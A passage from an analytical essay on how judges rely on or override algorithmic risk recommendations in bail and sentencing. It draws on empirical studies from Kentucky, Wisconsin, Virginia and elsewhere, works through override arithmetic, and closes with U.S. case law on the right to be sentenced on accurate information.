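The left side is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will offend or miss court, multiplied by the harm that would do to the judge's reputation. The right side is the chance that a defendant given money bail will stay in jail, multiplied by the harm that does to the judge. Suppose half of the defendants given money bail stay in jail, with a harm to the judge of 1 each, and misconduct by a released defendant has a harm of 5. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation halves the harm from misconduct to 2.5, because the judge can point to the legislature, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant has not changed.

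Anecdotes support both sides of this calculation. Albright cites reports that New York judges often said in court that the law had forced them to release people. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

The Kentucky recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have been deferring to lawmakers more than to an algorithm. A recommendation from a company's software might influence them less. Albright also cites research by David Hausman on American immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from a risk tool. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

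None of this shows whether Kentucky's judges relied on the recommendation too much, because Albright did not test whether the additional lenient decisions were right. If fear of blame had made judges too harsh, the recommendation may have corrected that. But a recommendation can protect judges from blame even when it is wrong. A judge who releases someone whose score is too low because of a missing record has the same excuse as one who releases someone with an accurate score.

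The recommendation also affected white defendants more than Black defendants, according to an earlier version of the study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024). Before the law, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. The law raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The 2025 version leaves out this analysis.

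Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places, but these judges could also have differed in other ways, such as experience.

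A summary of related research by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the Kentucky reform as a failure that did not increase the number of releases overall. That can be true even if Albright is right, because Albright measured whether the judge's first decision required money. A defendant who has to pay may be able to and be released, while one who doesn't have to pay may stay in jail for another reason.

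### When a recommendation becomes costly to ignore

Kentucky's recommendations were all lenient, but a recommendation to jail someone could put more pressure on a judge. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this pressure mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They argue that it could come from institutions, for example if overrides trigger audits, or from psychology, because the recommendation becomes a reference point and people feel a loss from that point more strongly than an equal gain.

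In the model, jailing someone needlessly has a cost *c*₁, and releasing someone who then offends or misses court has a cost *c*₂. A judge who weighs only these two costs releases anyone whose risk is no higher than

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If the tool recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant anyway, a bad outcome costs the judge an extra amount, Δ. The threshold for release falls to

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

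With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 4, the judge would normally release anyone with a risk of up to 20%. If Δ = 5, a recommendation of jail lowers the limit to 10%. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%, after giving the tool's advice its proper weight as evidence. By her own view of the harms, she should release him, but she jails him because releasing him would expose her to more blame.

This is over-reliance in an exact sense, and it wastes the judge's main advantage, information the tool lacks. Something she heard in court may have lowered her estimate from 30% to 15% without changing what happens to the defendant. Lenient recommendations have a similar effect in the other direction. If going against the tool's advice adds 1 to her penalty for jailing a harmless person, a recommendation of release raises her limit from 20% to 33%.

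McLaughlin and Spiess's model shows that a risk tool can sometimes improve decisions by giving no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge loses some information, but she can act on her own estimate without worrying about contradicting the tool. If judges feel this pressure mostly when the tool recommends jail, designers would also have it recommend jail less often. The model does not estimate how strong the pressure is for real judges, so it shows how over-reliance could happen but not how common it is.

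Elections provide some evidence on whether judges rely on recommendations too much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but pretrial misconduct barely changed. The judges' release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

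An approaching election gives a judge no new information about the defendant, so fear of blame is a more plausible reason for the change than better information. The small effect on misconduct also suggests that the extra detentions achieved little. But judges may become harsher before elections whatever a tool recommends, in which case some of the extra agreement would be a coincidence.

### The Wisconsin bail trial

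A randomised trial can show whether a tool makes decisions better or worse overall. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation based on its scores. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a person leave without depositing money. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The researchers could calculate the recommendation in every case, even when the judge didn't see it.

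| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge allowed a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The first row shows that agreement rates can overstate a tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the 2024 analysis, 70% is the rate of agreement when judges had not seen it. Agreement was 5.6 points higher when they had, and only that increase can reflect the tool's influence. The PSA moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

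To find out whether the influence was good or bad, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistakes. A judge can require only a signature bond from someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or require cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Researchers can observe only the first kind because of the selective labels problem.

Random assignment lets the researchers measure the change in mistakes without knowing how many there were. It makes the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond about the same in cases with the tool and cases without it. Suppose that share is 700 in every 1,000. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of them without the tool and 550 with it, needless cash bail rises from 140 cases to 150. In a real trial nobody knows the figure of 700, but the increase would be 10 whatever the total.

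Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) also found no clear benefit in an earlier analysis of the trial, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the result holds across gender and race.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA in every case. No group in the trial was handled that way, so they calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge did, whether or not the judge had its help. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

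If the tool is worse than the judge, a judge who relied on it heavily should have made more mistakes. The trial therefore provides some evidence against heavy reliance in that court, but much weaker evidence against occasional over-reliance. For example, if the tool changed 54 of the 948 decisions in which the judge saw it, making 36 worse and 18 better, the error rate would rise by less than two percentage points, which a trial of this size would probably not detect.

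Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in place of the judge, and it made worse decisions than the judge did. The model must date from October 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The test doesn't measure over-reliance, because the model replaced the judge instead of advising one. Advice in fluent prose might well persuade judges more than a score from 1 to 6 does, but finding out would require an experiment in which some of the advice was wrong.

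### People who take little notice

Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people rely too little on algorithms' advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw the advice predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better by relying on it more.

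Besides accuracy, advice can affect how much weight people give to risk. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a later experiment by Green and Chen (2021), in which risk scores made people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other considerations. Sonja Starr's small experiment with law students suggested the same effect. This may matter more at sentencing than at bail, because a sentencing judge has more to consider besides risk and could give a worse sentence even if the score improved the judge's prediction.

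Participants in these experiments also don't face voters or press coverage if a released defendant commits a murder. If judges follow recommendations mainly to avoid blame, an experiment in which no one can be blamed will miss the effect.

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her work criticises other researchers for assuming, without evidence, that people rely on such tools uncritically, and points out that judges differ widely in how closely they follow recommendations.

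Brandon Garrett, John Monahan and a colleague surveyed Virginia judges about risk assessment at sentencing. A strong majority agreed that judges should consider the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge in that position may believe a "low risk" score and still have nowhere suitable to send the offender, so a prison sentence does not necessarily mean the judge distrusts the tool.

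Differences between judges also make averages hard to interpret. If half the judges in a court ignore a tool and the other half follow it without thinking, its average effect may look modest, even though every defendant before the second group is exposed to the tool's errors.

### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on recommendations. They cite the Wisconsin trial and the high rate of overrides. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the influence of Virginia's sentencing recommendations fell over time, whereas growing dependence would have made it rise. They don't discuss Albright's Kentucky study, which seems to show a much stronger influence.

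The Kentucky and Wisconsin results are closer than they look. Near the cutoff, Kentucky's recommendation changed the decision in about 5 or 6 of every 100 cases. The Wisconsin trial found almost the same increase in agreement, 5.6 points. Albright's "30 to 40%" sounds larger because it is a relative increase, and few of those defendants had been avoiding money bail. Across all low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky, release without money bail rose by about 15 points, but following the recommendation in every case would have required a much larger rise. It favoured release without money bail for 90% of defendants, while judges had been granting it to about a third.

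The review shows convincingly that judges don't simply hand their decisions over to a tool. Its evidence is less useful on whether judges follow the tool when they shouldn't, because a judge who often overrides it can still accept its bad recommendations. The Virginia result could mean that judges became better at spotting errors, or only that they lost interest.

Albright's study shows that recommendations can influence judges for reasons unrelated to the defendant, which makes over-reliance more plausible. But it too does not identify any recommendation as wrong.

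### When the recommendation was wrong

An older study, *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012) by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, comes closer to a direct test. It used mistakes in the worksheets for Maryland's sentencing guidelines, which were advisory, like Virginia's. About one in ten worksheets gave a wrongly calculated recommendation. Two offenders with the same record and offence should have received the same recommendation, so if one worksheet contained a mistake, the researchers could see whether the sentence differed too.

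The recommendation itself did affect sentences. For drug offences, it accounted for about half of the link between recommended and actual sentences. The rest presumably arose because judges would have chosen similar sentences on their own. For violent offences, mistakes that made the recommendation too high had a similar effect, but judges responded more to mistakes that made it too low. Albright's explanation could account for this, because a recommendation that is too low makes a lenient sentence less risky for the judge.

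This is probably the best evidence of over-reliance at sentencing. The judge had the facts of the case, and someone could have caught many of the mistakes by checking the worksheet against the guidelines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite the study, but as evidence that judges anchor on numbers in general. They leave it out of their discussion of over-reliance, presumably because a guideline worksheet is not a risk score. The worksheet recommends a sentence based largely on the offence and the criminal record, and judges may give it more respect than a prediction about the future.

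Researchers could run a similar test on risk scores from the faulty OxRec software in the Netherlands. The probation services corrected the swapped formulas a few months before they suspended the tool, so there are scores from before and after the correction. If the services have kept each person's answers, researchers could recalculate the scores and link them to the probation advice and the sentences judges imposed.

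A person outside detention with a correct risk of 40% would have scored about 51% ("high") before the correction and about 40% ("medium") after it. Researchers could compare sentences from before and after the correction for people who gave the same answers and committed similar offences. To allow for other changes in sentencing, they could use people detained for less than six months as a comparison group, because the swap had never affected their scores. This would work only if the services fixed the separate six-month error at the same time, since otherwise the correction would have made those people's scores wrong. The period after the correction was short but should include thousands of people.

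If sentences were harsher while the scores were too high, the faulty scores would be the likely cause. That would show how far a wrong number can move a sentence when the judge also has the rest of the file. It would not mean the judges were careless, since they had almost no chance of discovering the swap. The comparison looks for a difference in averages across thousands of cases, so nobody would have to reconstruct the human judgement behind past advice, which the Dutch government says is impossible. But it also could not show whether the software had lengthened any particular person's sentence.

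## Whether overrides correct errors or add new ones

The case for letting judges override a tool assumes that they mostly do so when the tool is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how hard that condition is to meet.

Suppose a tool recommends either diversion or prison for each of 1,000 defendants, and 210 of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that a judge who knew all the facts would choose the other option. If a judge overrides 300 recommendations at random, about 21% of the overrides, or 63, correct errors. The other 237 replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises from 210 to 210 − 63 + 237 = 384.

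When there are only two options, each override either removes an error or adds one. If a judge makes *n* overrides and a share *h* of them land on real errors, the number of wrong decisions changes by

*n* × (1 − 2*h*)

The number falls only if *h* is more than half. The override rate, like the agreement rate, therefore shows nothing by itself.

Overriding also becomes riskier as tools improve. If only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a judge who overrides more than 100 will add more errors than she corrects, even if she catches all 50.

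### Virginia's diversion box

Most research on overrides concerns bail. The main exception is Stevenson and Doleac's work on sentencing in Virginia, which they circulated as a working paper in 2019 and published in 2024.

In July 2002 Virginia began scoring people statewide who were convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, if the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison and they had no violent convictions. If the score was below the cutoff, the probation officer or prosecutor who filled in the worksheet ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on its cover. A judge could reject the recommendation without explaining why, because the ordinary guideline sentence still counted as following the guidelines.

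To find out whether the box affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. A difference of a point or two on the worksheet is weak evidence of how dangerous someone is, so any sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably the effect of the box. They also checked whether age, race or criminal record changed suddenly there, which could mean that officials were adjusting scores to get the result they wanted. They found no sign of this.

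In the 2019 paper, people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a difference in sentence length of 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

The recommendations influenced judges, but judges overrode most recommendations for diversion. According to the 2019 paper, only 44% of the people recommended for diversion got it, compared with 16% of those not recommended. Not all of these decisions were the judge's, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and a plea agreement can fix the sentence. But some judges were plainly dismissive of the scores. Stevenson and Doleac quote one who said, "I also don't go to psychics."

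### No fall in imprisonment or reoffending

The comparison at the cutoff covers only people with borderline scores. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the two years before July 2002 with the two years after, for both people eligible for the worksheet and other felony defendants. A general change in how harshly Virginia's judges sentenced should show up in both groups, so any extra change among eligible people is probably due to the tool.

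In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the sentencing tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to the online appendix, the share of eligible people who went to jail or prison rose by about 1 percentage point, and the share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

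This is odd, because Virginia introduced the tool to divert people from prison. A possible explanation in the 2019 paper is that, after the tool was introduced, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk but about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have read an empty box as a warning, although it was supposed to leave the guideline sentence unchanged.

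In Virginia, a wrong score could apparently lengthen a sentence, which weakens the case for the compromise in which scores are supposed only to keep people out of prison. An officer who wrongly recorded a past jail term might have pushed a defendant over the cutoff and left him with a longer sentence than he would have received before the tool existed.

Virginia's tool for sexual offences had the opposite design and also had unintended effects. A high score could only raise the top of the guideline range, as happened to Christopher Brooks. Yet the 2019 paper found that after the state introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24% on average. Sentences rose for people with high scores but fell by more for people with low scores. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made them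 feel safer about being lenient, which fits Albright's account that recommendations protect judges from blame.

### What Virginia's judges were doing when they departed

If judges override a tool because they see that it has misjudged someone's risk, a better estimate of that risk should help predict their overrides. For the 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from a larger set of recorded facts and found that it did not help explain which recommendations judges departed from. This is evidence against the idea that judges were correcting the tool's predictions, but it isn't conclusive. The second score also came from court records, so it would not reflect anything a judge knew that the records left out.

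Judges' departures varied with defendants' characteristics. The online appendix compares people with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The differences, converted to percentages, are as follows.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more past terms in jail or prison added only 9. A judge who thinks youth reduces blame would resist this weighting, which would explain the leniency towards young people. Stevenson and Doleac read the departures as a sign that judges had aims other than the one the tool was built for. If so, many overrides that look like mistakes when judged by reoffending were deliberate.

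Some of the apparent mercy toward young defendants may come from judges ignoring age. The risk score adds points for youth, so if a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same score, the older man must have more points from other factors, probably a longer record. A judge who ignored both men's ages would still give the younger one a lighter sentence. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence removes part of this effect, since the guidelines also reflect the record, but probably not all of it. The same reasoning applies to unemployed defendants, because the worksheet of the time also added points for unemployment.

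The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether higher risk could account for them by adding a second risk estimate, which included race as a predictor, and the gap stayed at about 12%. Facts outside the record might explain some of it. But if judges depart from the score to help white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, discretion is adding an error that the formula did not produce.

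It is less clear whether the tool itself widened the racial gap. The 2019 paper found no evidence of this statewide, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Among the judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Albright (2023) also found a widening gap in Kentucky.

Judges used Virginia's tool less over time. In the 2019 paper, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and was mostly too small to distinguish from zero after that. In the early years, 45% to 50% of low-risk people got diversion, but by 2017 the share had fallen to 35% to 40%.

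### If Virginia's judges had always complied

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the tool. They conclude that fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people would have received longer sentences.

How many fewer people would have been in custody depends on what counts as following the tool, because "diversion" in Virginia could mean either probation or a shorter stay in jail for someone facing prison. Before the tool, about 76% of eligible people were going to jail or prison. According to estimates in the online appendix, this share would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if everyone below the cutoff had avoided custody, but by only about 7 points if those facing prison had instead spent a year in jail.

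In the 2019 paper, full compliance with the tool would have raised the chance of jail or prison for people under 23 by 15 percentage points compared with older defendants. The actual rise after the tool's introduction was 4 points, so judges' discretion prevented most of that increase.

The simulation does not estimate the effect on crime, because nobody knows what the people in prison would have done outside. Diverting more people would probably have led to some additional crime. The 2019 paper found that people just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than people just below it. That also counts against one explanation for the tool's failure to reduce reoffending, that prison was making high-risk people more likely to reoffend.

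Overrides in Virginia therefore had both good and bad results, and whether they helped overall depends on what a sentence is meant to achieve. Judges refused many diversions, which is a loss if the main goal is to reduce imprisonment, but their freedom to depart from the score is a benefit if a 19-year-old deserves more patience than a 40-year-old.

### Bail judges compared with their own tool

Mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions than in sentencing because bail has fewer competing aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The city's tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges rejected 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

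Some judges agree with a tool's ranking of defendants by risk and override it only because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers. To remove the effect of this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or are rearrested. At the same rate, the tool would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's choices led to three extra cases of misconduct for the same number of releases.

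The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, which is the selective labels problem again. But as in New York, all the judges see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone with a low score. Those judges' results show how low-scoring defendants behave when almost all are released. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.

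About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if they had released the same number in order of risk score. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Overrides improved on the tool's recommendations only for the roughly 10% of judges who outperformed it.

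The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool stayed between 87% and 98% when the researchers varied their methods. But it depends on extrapolating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Without any assumption about that behavior, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain. Estimates of the share range from 41% to 92% depending on the method, and cash bail seems to explain much of the poor performance. The tool never recommended cash bail, but judges imposed it in about 47% of cases, and defendants who could not pay stayed in jail. The study counts this as detention, even if the judge expected the defendant to pay and go home. When Angelova and colleagues counted only people released without cash bail, the share of judges who did worse than chance fell to 8%, although nearly all still did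 worse than the tool. Many judges may have been reasonably good at predicting who was dangerous but bad at predicting who could afford bail.

### What the better judges noticed

To see what made some judges better, the researchers separated those who were almost certainly worse than the tool from the rest. The better group was somewhat larger than the 10% who beat the tool. Misconduct among people released by the better group was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool would have achieved, while in the weaker group it was 3.5 points higher. The difference was more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

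The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and used the recorded facts in nearly the same way. Both also appeared to make the mistake of counting probation or parole status twice. The tool's risk score already included that status, but at any given score, both groups were about 14 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole.

The groups differed in how they used facts outside the record. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, to see how the judges would have done if they had kept to their usual habits. The better judges outperformed their model, whereas the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever made the better judges depart from habit was useful. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, the better judges were responding to *U*, the unrecorded facts, and the weaker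 ones mostly to *ε*, the noise.

A good example of such noise is a violent crime committed by someone other than the defendant. Judges sometimes heard the case of a person arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on release, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the next four shifts, judges in the weaker group became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other defendants, while the better group's release rate hardly changed.

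For a later version of the paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked the judges how much different factors mattered when they decided whether to set cash bail. The better judges put much more weight on mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographics such as race. The judges' decisions matched their answers. The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling, and the weaker ones more often set cash bail. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

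It is hard to tell in advance which judges will override well. Years of experience, political party, and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to be in the better group.

Sentencing judges might do better or worse than bail judges. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims at once. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suspect that even bail judges are reluctant to jail young defendants, so some of what looks like poor prediction in bail studies may be leniency. The bail data contain some evidence against this. Judges who did badly overall also did badly when the researchers looked only at younger defendants or only at older ones, which leniency toward the young wouldn't explain.

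The bail study also doesn't show how judges deal with wrong inputs. It measured how the people they released behaved, but not whether the data in the tool was correct. A judge could be excellent at spotting false entries in criminal records and still have poor results in the study because of other factors in her decisions.

### Rulings that fit no rule in Harris County

Manchanda and colleagues come closer to the problem of wrong records in their research on bail in Harris County, Texas. They compare magistrates' rulings with the kind of court data that a tool would use, but they do not examine any tool's advice, so their research includes no overrides.

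About 18% of the 21 magistrates' 22,361 rulings fitted none of the decision trees that best described their habits. All 100 that the researchers checked by hand had an explanation in the paperwork, as in these cases:

- One official record said that the magistrate had released the defendant without requiring cash bail, but the written reasons pointed the other way, and someone had ticked two contradictory boxes.
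- One defendant had missed court because he was in custody in another place at the time. The magistrate knew this and released him.
- Two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, but one attack was much more violent, which the database has no field for. Only the less violent man got release without cash bail.

An override can correct an error, as in the case of the man who missed court. A tool that used the county's data would have counted the absence against him, and a magistrate who released him anyway would have been right to disregard it. An override can also correct for a fact that the form leaves out, as in the two assault cases.

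The study doesn't establish that the unusual rulings were good ones, because it didn't follow what the defendants did next. An explanation in the file is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because most files probably contain some detail that isn't in the database, including files where the magistrate ruled as usual. Reading the files for 100 ordinary rulings in the same way would show whether such details were more common in the unusual ones.

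The magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule of always refusing would also have matched about 82% of their rulings. The 18% therefore doesn't mean that they followed subtle rules in the other 82%.

In similar cases, the magistrates agreed with themselves 76% of the time but with each other only about 55% of the time. The gap of 21 percentage points is more informative than either figure, because no two cases are identical and even a perfectly consistent magistrate might not reach 100%. Models of two of the magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If both magistrates had overridden a tool whenever it disagreed with their usual practice, at least one of them would have been overriding good recommendations for most of those young people.

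### Which faults a judge can catch

A judge may notice a fault that makes the score conflict with something in the case file or seen or heard in court. Many wrong entries and missing facts create such conflicts, but a formula that is wrong for everyone does not, because nothing about the individual defendant reveals the error.

| Fault | What could alert the judge |
|---|---|
| A wrong entry about the defendant | An objection from the defendant, or another document that contradicts it |
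| A fact that the form leaves out | The rest of the file, such as a psychiatric report |
| Weights from old or foreign data | Nothing in the case itself |
| Arrests counted in place of crimes | Nothing in the case itself |
| Swapped formulas or other software errors | Nothing, unless the result is absurd or someone recalculates it |

Whether a judge notices an error also depends on its size. She may well doubt a score of 90% for a first offender with a steady job, but she has no reason to doubt a score of 51% for someone whose correct score is 40%, which is roughly the error that the swapped OxRec formulas produced. She might override that score for some other reason and correct the error by luck, but she would be just as likely to override a correct score of 51%.

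Some evidence from outside the courts suggests that people can notice miscalculated scores. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and others, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that staff at a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect were more likely to override a recommendation if the software had miscalculated it. Maryland's judges, however, often followed miscalculated guideline recommendations. This may be because some mistakes were more obvious than others, or because hotline workers don't face voters.

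Even the hotline result does not prove that overrides reduced errors overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 210 of them wrong, suppose judges override 90 of the wrong ones (43%) and 110 of the 790 right ones (14%). They are three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, so they clearly have some ability to tell the two apart. But only 45% of their 200 overrides correct errors, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 210 to 230. Because right recommendations greatly outnumber wrong ones, even a modest rate of needless overrides can add more errors than judges correct.

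A court could audit how its own judges use overrides. It would take a random sample of past cases, check each input against the original records, and recalculate the recommendation with the correct inputs and a tested copy of the formula. That would show which recommendations were wrong when they were made. The court could then compare how often judges overrode the wrong recommendations and the right ones, separately for false entries and software faults. If the pattern in the table is correct, judges should override more often when an entry was false than when it was true, but about equally often whether or not the software had a fault.

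The sample would have to be random, not just cases in which someone complained, because people mostly complain about errors they notice. It would also need to be large if few recommendations were wrong. It would not reveal an error in the weights.

At sentencing, the court would also need to know whether the judge disputed the risk score or had another aim. Virginia's data include the scores and sentences of thousands of people whom judges refused to divert, but the judges did not have to say whether they disputed the score.

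## Who answers for a sentence based on wrong data

If a judge doesn't have to say how she used a score, it is hard to tell later whether a mistake in it affected the sentence. Several people have usually handled the information before it reaches her, and each can give a fair reason why someone else should have caught the mistake.

Suppose a police clerk records a robbery conviction against the wrong man because he has the same name as the robber. The false conviction moves his risk score from medium to high, and the judge sends him to prison instead of putting him on probation. If the error comes to light, the excuses might run as follows:

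- The clerk kept the record for the police, and thinks anyone using it in court should have confirmed it.
- The probation officer had instructions to copy convictions from that record.
- The developer's formula gave the right result for the answers that the officer entered.
- The agency that chose the tool had told judges that the score was only advice.
- The judge trusted an official report, and the defence lawyer didn't object to it.

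In Eric Loomis's case, Northpointe had designed the COMPAS risk assessment for other uses, the corrections department had cautioned against using it to set the severity of a sentence, and the judge later said it had made no difference to the sentence.

Only the judge can impose the sentence, so she is formally responsible for it. But the defendant or the probation officer has a better chance of catching a false entry, and usually only the developer or the agency can catch outdated weights or a software fault. American judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, so the main remedy is a new sentence, which an appeals court can order without deciding who was to blame.

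### The right to be sentenced on accurate information

The American right to an accurate basis for a sentence goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). In June 1945 Townsend, who was 29 and had no lawyer, pleaded guilty in Pennsylvania to two robberies and two burglaries. The judge read out his record, which included a car theft in 1933, a stolen saxophone in 1937 and a break-in in 1938. But courts had found Townsend not guilty of the car theft and the break-in, and a magistrate had dismissed the saxophone charge. Townsend told the judge that his brother had committed the break-in, and that he himself had been tried for it but was not guilty. The judge went on to the next item, and later sentenced him to ten to twenty years.

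The Supreme Court reversed because the sentence rested on assumptions about Townsend's record that were "materially untrue". This violated due process whether the prosecution had misinformed the judge or the judge had misread the file, even though the sentence was within the legal limits. But the Court said that an honest mistake after a careful search for the truth may be consistent with due process, and it stressed that a lawyer could have corrected the record.

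A year later, in *Williams v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sentencing judge may use information from outside the courtroom. The jury had recommended life imprisonment, but the trial judge sentenced the defendant to death after considering information about his criminal record from people his lawyer could not cross-examine. Defendants therefore have a right to accurate information but limited means of testing it, including when the information is a risk score in a pre-sentence report.

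*United States v. Tucker* (1972), which the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Larry A. Tiepelman* (2006) recounts, extended the right to be sentenced on accurate information to a case where the sentencing judge had made no obvious mistake. In 1953 a federal judge considered three earlier felony convictions when sentencing Tucker. Another court later found two of them invalid because Tucker had had no lawyer. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration, since the sentence might have been different if the judge had known. A defendant can therefore have a valid claim even if everyone who supplied or used the wrong information has a good excuse.

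### Wisconsin's two-part test

*Tiepelman* sets out what a defendant in Wisconsin has to prove. Larry Tiepelman was on probation for a fraud offence until a court revoked it in 2003. Judge Edward Leineweber then sentenced him to 12 years in prison after misreading an accurate pre-sentence report. Leineweber said the report showed "something over twenty prior convictions", but it showed 20 charges, only five of which had led to convictions by the time of the offence.

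Under the test, Tiepelman had to show that some of the information was inaccurate and that the judge had actually relied on it. The state could then keep the sentence only by proving that the error was harmless. Some lower courts had also required defendants to prove "prejudicial" reliance, meaning reliance that had harmed them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court called this illogical, because once a defendant has proved harm, the state has nothing left to disprove. The state had by then agreed that Tiepelman should get a new sentence, so the justices did not decide how certain a court must be that an error was harmless.

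Wrong information counts as relied on if it "formed part of the basis for the sentence", even if it wasn't the main reason. Appeal judges look in the transcript for signs that the sentencing judge paid explicit attention to it, and they have reached quite different results.

In *State v. Groth* (2002), a prosecutor claimed that the defendant beat pregnant women, then admitted that he could find no basis for the claim. The trial court denied relying on it, but the appeal court read the transcript and thought the trial court very likely had. A 2013 case concerned a mistake about a mandatory minimum sentence. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin Supreme Court sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013), the trial judge explicitly and repeatedly referred to the wrong penalty, and the defendant did not need to point to "magic words" linking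 those references to the sentence.

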